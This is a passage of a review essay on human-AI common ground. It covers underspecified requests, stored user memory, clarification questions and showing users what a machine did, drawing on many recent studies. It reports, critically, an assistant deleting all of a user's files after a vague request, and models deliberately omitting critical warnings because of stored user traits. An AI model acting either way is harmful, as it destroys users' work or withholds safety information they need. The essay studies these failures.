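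Participants divided 100 points among the shapes to show what they thought the message meant. They gave the intended shape 60 points on average. In an earlier experiment with the same task, people gave it 71 points when they thought the speaker was an adult and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old.

Afterward, the researchers explained the reasoning and asked participants how likely it was that ChatGPT could reason this way. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Many participants who gave the highest rating had earlier interpreted ChatGPT's messages as if it chose words without much thought.

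Some of them had probably not solved the puzzle until the researchers explained it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people may think ChatGPT is able to choose the most helpful word without expecting it to do so. They cite a 2023 experiment in which speakers took less account of a computer's viewpoint than a person's, until the researchers presented the computer as a partner with a shared goal. People's answers to a questionnaire about a machine's abilities can therefore be a poor guide to how they will interpret it or what they will tell it.

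Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, reported much better results in a task where the machine was clearly a teammate. The 114 participants monitored four drones using 24 changing numbers on a screen and clicked on any number that reached a dangerous level. A briefing before each round told them about either most or only a few of the problems to come. A voice assistant then called out problems as they arose, but it never had time to describe them all.

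For some participants, the assistant described each problem in full, in order, until its time ran out. For the others, it used a model of what the briefing had told them. If they already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, for example, it said only "battery low" and used the saved time to warn them about something else.

After these shortened alerts, participants' first clicks were correct 92.7% of the time. Someone using only the literal words would have been right 29% of the time. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a short alert ended than after a full one, but because short alerts took much less time to say, participants still found the problem about half a second sooner. Overall, participants with this assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. Almost all the benefit came in rounds where the briefing had covered few of the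 problems.

The gap between 29% and 92.7% reflects more than inference. The numbers were on the screen, so a participant who heard "battery low" could look at the four battery levels and see which was low. However, Das and colleagues found that people were more likely to click first on a number they already expected to cause trouble, even after accounting for the displayed values. The two assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when, so the higher detection rate cannot be attributed to short alerts alone.

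Participants knew that the assistant had received the same briefing as they had, so they had common ground that ChatGPT's users in the earlier experiment lacked. The assistant also had correct information about the participants, because the researchers controlled the briefings. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to guess what its user knows. A short alert based on a wrong guess could fail for the same reason as a short request from a user who overestimates what the assistant knows.

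### Do people's errors run one way?

A belief about what a machine knows can be judged too high or too low only against a correct answer. There is one for factual questions, and people mostly expected too much of machines. People both overestimated and underestimated what a machine can see, as the experiments with the cup and the robot Pepper showed. The speakers who described a small hammer knew which pictures the agent could not see, but did not use that knowledge when choosing their words.

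The communication studies did not compare what people expected of machines with what the machines could do. Mayn and colleagues did not test which messages ChatGPT would have sent, so their participants may have underestimated it or guessed about right. We also can't tell whether the people who relied on a modern computer to allow for their viewpoint judged it accurately, because its requests were recordings that could not adapt to anyone.

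Experiments also detect overestimation more easily than underestimation. In everyday use, people who underestimate an assistant don't give it the task, so researchers have no wrong answer to count. Steyvers and colleagues gave every participant a question and an answer, so their experiment couldn't capture this mistake. The shortage of evidence for underestimation may be due more to the design of the experiments than to how people judge assistants.

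None of these experiments measured what people think an assistant remembers about them. The nut allergy example depends on that belief, which could differ from beliefs about the assistant's general knowledge. Someone might trust a chatbot on chemistry, for example, but assume that it forgets every conversation.

### Beliefs about last year's machine

An accurate belief about what machines know can become wrong as machines improve. The effect of a computer partner on listeners reversed between a 2011 study and a 2021 study. Loy and Demberg attribute the reversal to rising expectations of computers. Their comparison of modern and outdated computers supports this explanation, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

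People's expectations of machines may rise more slowly than the machines' abilities. People learn about a machine mainly by using it, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that they learn more from failures than from successes. Suppose someone asked an assistant to compare train fares in 2024, saw it fail and never asked again. By late 2026 a newer version might do the task easily, but this person would have no reason to try it and find out. Their silence about fares could then mislead a system that is trying to learn their preferences.

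New abilities can also lead people to expect too much. A user who sees an assistant manage a difficult task may assume it can now do every easier task, as in the calculus example. Experience won't necessarily correct such beliefs, since regular users in the 2025 survey understood chatbots no better than other people. A designer who measured how often people tell one version of an assistant about an allergy would therefore need to measure it again for the next version, even if the same people used both.

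## 2025 and 2026: what people leave out of requests to language models

When someone leaves a detail out of a request, a language model that answers without asking about it has to fill it in from another source. Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot to plan a week in China in July without mentioning visas, the heat, their budget or how far they can walk. The model can fill these gaps from typical cases in its training, the rest of the conversation or stored information about the user.

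What people typically want works like the prior in Bayes' rule. If 80 of every 100 people who send the same travel request want hotels and the rest want hostels, a model that always plans hotel stays fails 20 people in every 100.

A model can use clues in the conversation, such as an earlier remark about a bad knee, to correct the typical answer. The request itself may also contain a clue. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests models on 400 requests for advice, based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. A refugee without papers might ask how to feed a family and not mention their legal status, because it is part of everyday life for them. But an elaborate workaround for a simple problem can suggest that the obvious solution is unavailable to them, and a model that misses this will recommend it anyway.

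Stored information, such as a record of past bookings, can identify the 20 who want hostels, provided that it is accurate and still applies.

### Requirements that models meet without being told

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model's default behavior meets requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts already in use, and a language model generated others by listing possible failures or analyzing weak outputs. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each of the main test prompts stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten, with the selection rotating between prompts.

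Leaving out a requirement lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. Overall, models could infer the unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, meaning that more than 98% of outputs met it. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travelers about the weather.

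Defaults also change when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that most updates changed little or improved the results. But performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Users who had stopped asking for skimmable text because the May version produced it unprompted could no longer rely on that in August.

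Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. For instance, GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

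Both averages fell by less than the 22.6 points lost by leaving a requirement out, so stating all 19 was probably still better than stating none. A program that searched for the best requirements to state did better, raising Llama's average by 3.8 points while shortening the prompts by more than 40%. Newer models may cope better with long lists, but the result shows that leaving out a requirement can be sensible if the writer knows what the model will do without it. Developers often don't seem to know this, since models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the researchers left them out.

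This experiment tested conventions more than individual preferences, since many developers might share its requirements. Defaults do much worse with particulars. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between one and 15 details from long descriptions of photographs and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, reconstruct the descriptions. Without asking questions, it recovered about 15% of the missing details. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because a model can guess that readers like a summary, but not which side of a particular photograph the cat is on.

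### Well-sourced answers to a different question

When a request leaves something out, a model's wrong guess about it is harder to notice in a long report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write up what they find. They asked three junior researchers to use one for two weeks and revise any question whose answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked some of the scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison.

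Wen and colleagues then used a language model to make the same kinds of omission in questions from three existing test sets, and checked the results by hand. The edits removed scope and preferences, and replaced technical terms with vague ones, such as "a fungus" for the species *Duddingtonia flagrans*. Three agents answered the complete and the altered questions, and another model scored how well each answer covered the complete question. These are the average scores for ResearchQA, the largest set.

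| Agent | Complete question | Without preferences | Without scope | With vague terms | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 69.4% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 49.6% | 46.6% | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 76.3% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 33.4% |

Vague terms lowered scores the most in this set and in DeepResearch Bench. In the third set, ScholarQA-Bench, missing scope lowered scores slightly more, but most of the effects of single omissions there could be due to chance.

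Wen and colleagues did not test any explanation for why missing preferences did the least harm. One possible reason is that an agent can find the right material without knowing whether the reader wants a table. Without the scope, agents used more search terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had found, which suggests that they were relying more on their training. Removing preferences had no significant effect of this kind. The scoring may also have hidden some of the harm, since an answer can cover the right content in a form that the reader can't use. Only 27 ResearchQA questions contained a preference to remove, compared with 274 that contained a scope, so the estimates for preferences are less certain.

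"Preference" also has a narrower meaning here than in reward inference, where it covers both the population a researcher wants to know about and the format of the report. The finding therefore doesn't mean that agents can safely guess what people want.

Two medical questions show when a default works. One was about inhaling the drug tranexamic acid to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Removing the surgery from the question shifted DR Tulu's answer toward bleeding in the lungs and lowered its score from 83% to 42%. The other was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing the severity did not change the score, because the answer discussed severe cases anyway.

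Even with all three changes, the share of the agents' cited sources that supported the claims they were cited for did not fall significantly. Readers could therefore check every reference and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

With all three changes, the agents showed no sign of noticing the problem in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the test set. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and carried on. For three of the four kinds of altered question, those answers lost more coverage than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. A stated assumption still shows the reader what to correct.

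### Questions that rely on a picture

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, added missing details to 653 real questions with images from Korean online communities. A language model rewrote each question to make its meaning explicit, and people checked the results. One person had posted a picture from a video game and asked whether there were any baby dragons besides the three shown. The rewritten question named the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the quest.

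All six models tested on both versions of the questions scored higher on the explicit one, by 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, while that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less than the rewriting did, raising its score on the original questions to about 55.6%. Searching requires the right words, which the original questions often lacked.

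Some of the gain came from information the person asking may never have had. The rewriting model read details from the images and used the web to check names. Someone whose dog had torn a strip of wood off the bottom of a wall asked where to buy a replacement, and may not have known it was called a skirting board. Choi and colleagues also discarded questions that strong models answered easily, so explicit wording might help less with everyday questions.

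The people who posted these questions were writing for other people, some of whom would have played the same game. Their omissions are therefore weak evidence of what they would expect a machine to know.

### Why people leave things out

The dragon question and the skirting-board question both lacked a name, but probably for different reasons. A learner needs the reason for an omission before it can treat the omission as evidence, for example when someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon without mentioning price.

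- They may think the assistant already knows their budget. Price could matter a great deal to them.
- They may be saving effort. If they expect a wrong guess to cost them little, the omission is weak evidence that price is unimportant. If they expect to correct the assistant later, it is hardly evidence at all.
- They may not know that prices triple that week. Their silence then doesn't reveal what they would want if they knew.
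- They may not have decided how much to spend. There is no settled preference to recover, and a learner that infers one has made it up.

*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that people leave things out of their requests for several reasons. They prefer quick results to careful planning, assume that a fluent assistant can work out what they mean, and often start before they have formed a clear goal. They also know some of what they want only intuitively and struggle to put it into words. In one example, a person asks for advice on being more productive without realizing that they are burned out. This position paper draws on earlier research and does not test how much each cause contributes.

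No study described here identifies why users ordinarily leave details out. Yang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues removed details themselves and measured what happened, which can't show why a user would omit them. The junior researchers made real revisions, but they did so after reading an answer, so they may have added something they had taken for granted or something they had just learned or decided.

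The photograph study comes closest to ruling out indecision as a cause of omissions. In its second part, M R and colleagues asked 76 people to describe a picture so that an AI system could reproduce it. People left out details that they later supplied when the assistant asked. They can't have been undecided about what they wanted, because the picture stayed in view. They may have been saving effort, especially since they knew that questions would follow, or they may not have realized which details the system needed.

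*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of task requests that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, as more people did things like paste in an essay without saying what to do with it. Among opening messages, which have no earlier conversation to rely on, the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to expect the system to infer more, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT also gained many new users in those years, so the change may reflect different people rather than changed beliefs. All the prompts came from conversations that users had chosen to make public. A missing verb is also often easier to infer than a missing detail such as the user's budget.

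Other data don't show a general move toward shorter or simpler requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that messages to Microsoft's Bing Copilot became about 1.5 times as complex over the study period, while sentences in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, became slightly shorter.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants writing instructions for long projects gave more detail to an AI system than to human colleagues because they thought the system would follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. For these participants, at least, the main problem was not that they assumed the system shared their knowledge.

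People can also leave things out of a request because they expect too little of the system. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes users who thought they had to give an agent one step at a time. They typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. A learner that assumed these users had asked for everything they wanted would have been wrong, although the users had underestimated the agent.

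### When the assistant can look it up

People are sometimes right to assume that an assistant knows what they leave out of a request, because some assistants can search a user's email, calendar and bank records. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test for such assistants, includes the example of finding out which restaurant someone orders from every Friday. An assistant with this access can work out what a user means by "the usual".

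A single request can combine a correct assumption about what the assistant knows with a wrong one. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow. Past reservations reveal the restaurant, but not the time or the number of guests for this booking. The researchers built 130 tasks around one fictional user and gave seven models a record of 3,051 things this user had done on their phone. Another model played the user and answered questions.

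Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but completed only 47.7% of the tasks fully as the user wanted. It chose correctly for 76.3% of the details that the record could supply and for 51.3% of those that only the user knew. It asked the user about only 44% of the latter.

Some models recognized that a detail was missing and guessed, while others never treated the detail as a choice. For example, when a request for a round trip gave no dates, one agent left the app's pre-filled dates in place. The researchers had tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' defaults, so accepting a default would probably work more often in everyday use than in the tests.

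More history helped only with details the history contained. Seeing the 50 most relevant events raised one model's (Qwen3.8-27B) score on details in the record from 35% to 63%, but its score on details that only the user knew hardly changed. It asked about 21.2% of those details when it had the full history, down from 33.6% when it had none. This could easily mislead users, because an assistant that picks the right restaurant without asking may also seem to know how many people are coming.

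A record of what someone did also doesn't always show what they want now. In some of the tasks, the user's habits had changed, for instance from window seats to aisle seats. The models chose correctly less often in these tasks than in the test as a whole.

Many assistants also store short statements about a user, which can lose the context that made them true. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The stored preference looks relevant because it and the request both concern audio, so the assistant may recommend fast tracks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. The best method of sorting memories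 by topic, instead of presenting them as a single list, reduced this leakage by an average of 8.8% across seven models.

Models also infer too much from what they store. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about invented people. Between 35% and 49% of each model's personalized claims went beyond the evidence. An assistant that saves such claims can later treat its own guesses as facts about the user.

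Stored traits about a user can lead a model to leave out important information, such as a warning. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models with and without these traits and counted answers that lacked critical information. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share rose from 5% without the traits to 18% and 33% in two conditions with them. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 3% to 10% and 15%. Most of DeepSeek's reasoning with stored traits included an explicit decision to omit information because of the user. A passing remark can become a stored trait, so someone who once wanted a quick answer may get incomplete ones long afterward without knowing why.

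Stored information is also least likely to help with new kinds of task. Jo and colleagues point out that people are most likely to give vague instructions when a task is unfamiliar, and that the assistant then has little or no relevant history.

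## 2021 to 2026: asking questions and showing people what the machine knows

An assistant with no useful record of a user can still ask questions. One question would settle whether to put nuts in the user's curry. But questions take up the user's time, so the assistant has to decide when to ask, and it usually decides using the same beliefs about the user that may have misled it.

### When a question is worth its cost

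Suppose the assistant in the allergy example receives the request "Order me a curry" and puts the probability of a nut allergy at p. Serving nuts to someone with an allergy costs 20, leaving them out needlessly costs 4, and asking costs 2 and always brings the right answer. The expected costs are

include nuts = 20 × p

leave nuts out = 4 × (1 − p)

ask = 2

| Probability of an allergy | Include nuts | Leave nuts out | Ask | Cheapest choice |
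|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% (pragmatic learner) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2 | Include nuts |
| 32% (mixed learner) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2 | Ask |
| 45.7% (correct if people think the assistant already knows) | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2 | Ask |
| 50% (literal learner) | 10 | 2 | 2 | Leave nuts out or ask |

Asking is the best choice whenever p is between 10% and 50%. The pragmatic learner, which assumes people think it knows nothing about them, estimates p at just under 10% and orders the nuts. If people actually think it already knows, it should have asked.

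This mistake can last a long time. The learner expects about 17 allergies among the 175 people who send the short request, so it estimates that including nuts for all of them costs 333 and asking all of them costs 350. In fact 80 of them have an allergy, and including nuts costs 1,600. If the learner had asked the first 20 people, about nine would have reported an allergy, instead of the two it expected. Even by its own estimate, those 20 questions would have cost only about 2 more in total than ordering the nuts. But a calculation that treats each order separately ignores what the answers reveal about the learner's model of people, so the learner doesn't ask the questions that would show the model is wrong. Complaints would eventually show this too, at a cost of 20 each.

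If the learner thought that even 1% of people with an allergy assumed it knew about it, its estimate would rise above 10% and it would ask instead. But this result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If the penalty for asking were 3 instead of 2, asking would be best only for estimates between 15% and 25%, and both the mixed learner and a learner with the correct 45.7% would leave out the nuts without asking.

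OpenAI (2025) gives related advice, without numbers, in the October edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In one example, a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and it deletes all the files. OpenAI wants models to avoid such mistakes by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and by asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model therefore has to judge when to ask and which assumptions are risky, but the pragmatic learner would rate its own assumption as fairly safe.

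### Questions that show what a robot has learned

A question also shows people what the assistant doesn't know. Someone asked about nut allergies learns that the assistant didn't know about theirs, and may then mention that they can't eat shellfish either. The question improves the person's partner model as well as the assistant's estimate of what the person wants.

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) designed a robot that takes both effects into account. In their main example, a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. It knows where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. It asks questions by showing the person two movements to choose between.

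The usual method picks the question that should give the robot the most information. It might ask the person to choose between a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and never stacks them. The robot learns a lot about height from the choice, but the person will probably think, wrongly, that it is also unsure about stacking. A question designed only to inform the person might instead show two movements that both stack the dishes, one going low and then high and the other high and then low. The person can see that only the height is in doubt, but the robot learns nothing from their answer because the average height is the same in both. A good compromise is to show one movement that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes.

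To find such compromises, the robot gives each possible question a score:

score = expected information about the person's preferences + λ × probability the person assigns to what the robot has really learned

A larger λ gives more weight to informing the person. The second term requires a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people judge what the robot has learned by its last few questions, and expect the movements in a question to resemble the learned behavior, both on average and in how much they vary.

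Suppose the robot has learned to miss the stack by 0, with no variation, and to carry dishes at an average height of 0.5, with a typical variation of 0.3. A question showing two movements that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly. If one of the movements missed the stack by 1, the average and the variation for stacking would each be off by 0.5. The model would treat that question as exp(−(0.5² + 0.5²)) = 0.61 times as likely to come from this robot as the exact match.

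As answers accumulate, the robot has less to learn, so the second term matters more. Habibian and colleagues proved that the robot moves toward purely revealing questions over time if the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers match them.

In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, and correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. In simulations, users learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only to help it learn than from random questions. With the combined method, they learned much more about the robot, and it learned their preferences just as fast. The simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, so this test favored the combined method.

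Two small studies with a real robot arm are better evidence. In the first, ten people answered eight questions per task, using both the informative and the combined method. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused. Their ratings of the robot's learned behavior did not differ significantly between the two methods, although a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

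The second study tested what people believed the robot had learned. Ten new participants taught it to put a cup on a shelf, but the researchers had prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve informative questions, participants were unsure about everything, including the preferences the robot had learned. After twelve questions from the combined method, they recognized that it had learned which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put the cup, but not which cup to take.

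In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They typically stopped after about six questions with the combined method but answered all twelve with the informative method. The combined method improved people's beliefs about the robot and saved them effort, with no detectable effect on how well the robot learned. It also offers a practical way to check a learner's progress, which Devidze and colleagues recommended doing to decide when to stop teaching.

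Some participants did not know how to answer when one movement got the height right and the other got the stacking right. The method may also have a side effect if people assume the assistant already knows whatever it doesn't ask about. If it asks only how spicy the curry should be, they might think it knows about the allergy. A later experiment with a chatbot suggests a different danger, that people relax most about the parts of a task the assistant *did* ask about.

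### Feeling understood and getting a correct answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use a simulated assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the request left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the participant could install it or have someone else do it.

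Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. The others got replies straight away. Each person received three replies, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
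| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher, so a questionnaire about trust alone would not have detected the change in their behavior.

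The experiment could not show whether questions make replies more accurate, because the researchers had planted the errors. The questions did help with preferences, as participants asked for a change to suit their taste in 11% of cases after answering questions, compared with 19% without them. Some of the extra acceptance of correct replies was therefore deserved. But participants became more accepting without becoming noticeably better at telling correct replies from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

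Participants accepted 60% of replies unchanged when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the remaining part. For example, a participant might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, then receive a plan that followed this preference but missed the deadline because the lock took two weeks to arrive.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make people feel the matter is settled, or that a reply that follows their stated preference may look well considered. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because whenever the assistant asked a question, its reply followed the answer. Participants also sent prewritten requests and the results did not affect them, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for a real purchase.

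In this experiment, a learner that treats acceptance as approval would have recorded approval of 52% of the wrong replies after asking questions, compared with 39% without them. Asking questions could therefore give the learner better information about what people say they want, but less reliable feedback on the replies they receive.

### Showing what the machine did

People can correct a mistake only if they notice it. Poelitz and colleagues built their common-ground benchmark around a puzzle in which mistakes are sometimes hard to notice. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker has to recreate it from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. Forty people worked with GPT-4.1, half as helpers and half as workers. In some pairs the helper could see the worker's progress, and in others the two relied on text messages alone.

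Pairs recreated the pattern more often when the helper could see the work, but they did not use significantly fewer words in total. Their accuracy did not improve across four puzzles that used the same pieces. The study did not directly measure what participants believed about the model's knowledge.

When earlier researchers hid the work area from pairs of people, the partners compensated by describing things in more detail and asking for clarification more often. Surprisingly, clarifications and corrections became rarer in the pairs with GPT-4.1. In one exchange, a participant placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see their progress and gave the next instruction.

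*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) then investigated why the model so rarely asked which piece a person meant. As the worker, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. The probabilities behind its choices averaged 97%, but when the researchers separately asked it to give every piece a probability, its average confidence in the chosen piece was 55%, close to its actual accuracy. So it could express uncertainty when asked, but it seldom acted on it. When the researchers replayed the instructions, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%.

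The models' stated uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer, but it hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, even though errors increased sharply. GPT-4.1 often moved most of its confidence to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A model that is confident in the wrong piece has as little reason to ask a question as the pragmatic learner that puts the chance of an allergy at 9.5%.

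A machine that can't be relied on to ask questions can still describe what it did. To test this, the researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which the model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants took the helper's role and decided whether to accept each move. They saw the same moves, but the information shown with them varied.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
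|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubt expressed when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding about five words to describe the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and did not affect acceptance of right ones.

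Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. A real assistant would not have those answers. Doubt based on the model's own uncertainty was often misplaced. It appeared on 13 right moves as well as 29 wrong ones, and people accepted fewer of those right moves. Overall, this kind of doubt did not do significantly better or worse than the description alone.

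People were judging recordings, so the extra information changed their beliefs about the moves but could not change the moves. In live work, someone who notices a wrong piece still has to explain which one they meant. The description still has an advantage over questions and expressions of doubt, because it does not depend on the machine detecting that it might be wrong. An assistant that writes "I've ordered a korma with cashews" gives a person with an allergy a chance to object, even if the assistant rates an allergy as unlikely.

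### Choosing among interpretations of a database query

A description shows people one interpretation, and they may not realize there were others. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) presents a system that turns plain-language requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and shows people several interpretations of a request. Even human experts often have to ask what a request means. In a collection of 2,459 conversations with SQL experts, 31.9% contained an instruction that needed clarification.

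The system has a language model write about 50 possible queries for a request and runs them on a test database. It groups queries that return similar results, because users have no reason to care about differences that do not affect the output. It then asks whether the final query should include a particular element, and removes the queries that don't fit the answer. It chooses the element with the highest expected information gain:

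information gain = uncertainty before the answer − average uncertainty after the answer

With eight equally likely interpretations, a question that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, and three such questions identify the right one. A question that separates one interpretation from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits on average.

In simulations that answered the system's questions according to a known interpretation, this method often needed only three to five questions, while simpler methods could need many more. Twelve computer science students and professionals then used the system for five tasks. They rated it 5.7 out of 7 for efficiency and 5.5 for control over the result. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether their queries were more accurate than with an ordinary chatbot.

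The clearest effect was on what users noticed. Four said they had not realized a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One participant realized that a request for films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two.

The system can offer only the interpretations it has generated. Seven of the twelve participants could not find their original interpretation in at least one task, although they found another that satisfied them. Jonnavittula and Losey's work on choice sets concerned the opposite problem, in which the learner's choice set includes options the person doesn't have. Here the person wants an option that the system did not generate, and more questions about the existing list can't reveal it.

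Information gain also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. If an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to want a mild or a hot curry, asking about spice gains one bit. If it thinks there is a 9.5% chance that the person has an allergy, asking about that gains about 0.45 bits. A system that maximizes information would ask about spice first, although a wrong guess about the allergy could do far more harm. The same criticism applies to the first term in the robot's score.

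### When there is no settled preference to recover

The study of database queries assumed that users knew what they wanted, but five of the twelve found an interpretation they considered more useful than their original one. Jo and colleagues argue that people often work out what they want as they go along, and that much alignment research overlooks this. Methods for asking questions usually treat people as already knowing the answer. Jo and colleagues make the same criticism of the cooperative game in which the person knows the reward function and the robot has to learn it.

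The "Fantasia problem" in their title refers to a Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. In their account, an assistant acts like the broom when it treats an early, half-formed request as a full set of instructions. It may make decisions the user has not yet thought about. Its first suggestion may then anchor the user's thinking, or the user may be satisfied at the time and regret the result later.

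To illustrate this, they gave invented requests to two systems that researchers had trained to work with users over several messages. One, CollabLLM, often produced a finished answer too soon. The other, STaR-GATE, asked too many questions, often irrelevant ones. When a user wanted help improving a paragraph of a children's story, STaR-GATE asked about the user's background, interests and social life.

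Background information did not reliably help. In three requests for advice about studying, CollabLLM asked useful questions when it had no information about the user, but moved quickly to general tips when told the user was a doctoral student with depression. Ning and colleagues similarly found that a model with a full history asked about fewer of the details that only the user knew.

Jo and colleagues wrote the requests and judged the answers themselves, and no users took part. Their examples show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen or whether people with unsettled goals would have done better with the replies the researchers preferred.

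The best reply to the objection is that people who are undecided about some things are usually sure about others. Someone who has no idea what to have for dinner still knows about their nut allergy, and a learner can be right or wrong about that. In the photograph study by M R and colleagues, people could also see the details they had left out, so there was something for a learner to recover.

A question can help someone decide the parts that are unsettled. The five database users changed their minds because the system showed them concrete alternatives and what each would produce. This supports the claim that intentions develop during a task, but it also suggests that clarification can be useful while that happens. But the alternatives have to leave people room to choose. One participant felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

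The reasoning about costs also survives the objection. Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant should minimize

expected harm from a wrong response + λ × cost of getting more information

where λ reflects how much the designer wants to avoid bothering people. This is the comparison in the allergy example, with a broader idea of harm that includes making a decision the user should have made. They acknowledge that such harm is hard to measure, that the right λ may differ between people, and that many users prefer quick answers to being made to reflect.

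The objection applies more strongly to how a learner uses the answers. A choice someone makes while still exploring is weak evidence of a lasting preference, particularly if the assistant suggested the options. A learner that stores the choice as a settled fact may stop asking while the person is changing their mind.

Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant infer which stage of a task the user has reached, and ask more and decide less in the early stages. Because people may find it harder to predict an assistant whose behavior changes, they suggest that the interface show the inferred stage and let the user go back. They have not tested this, but it would make one of the assistant's assumptions about the user visible and easy to correct.
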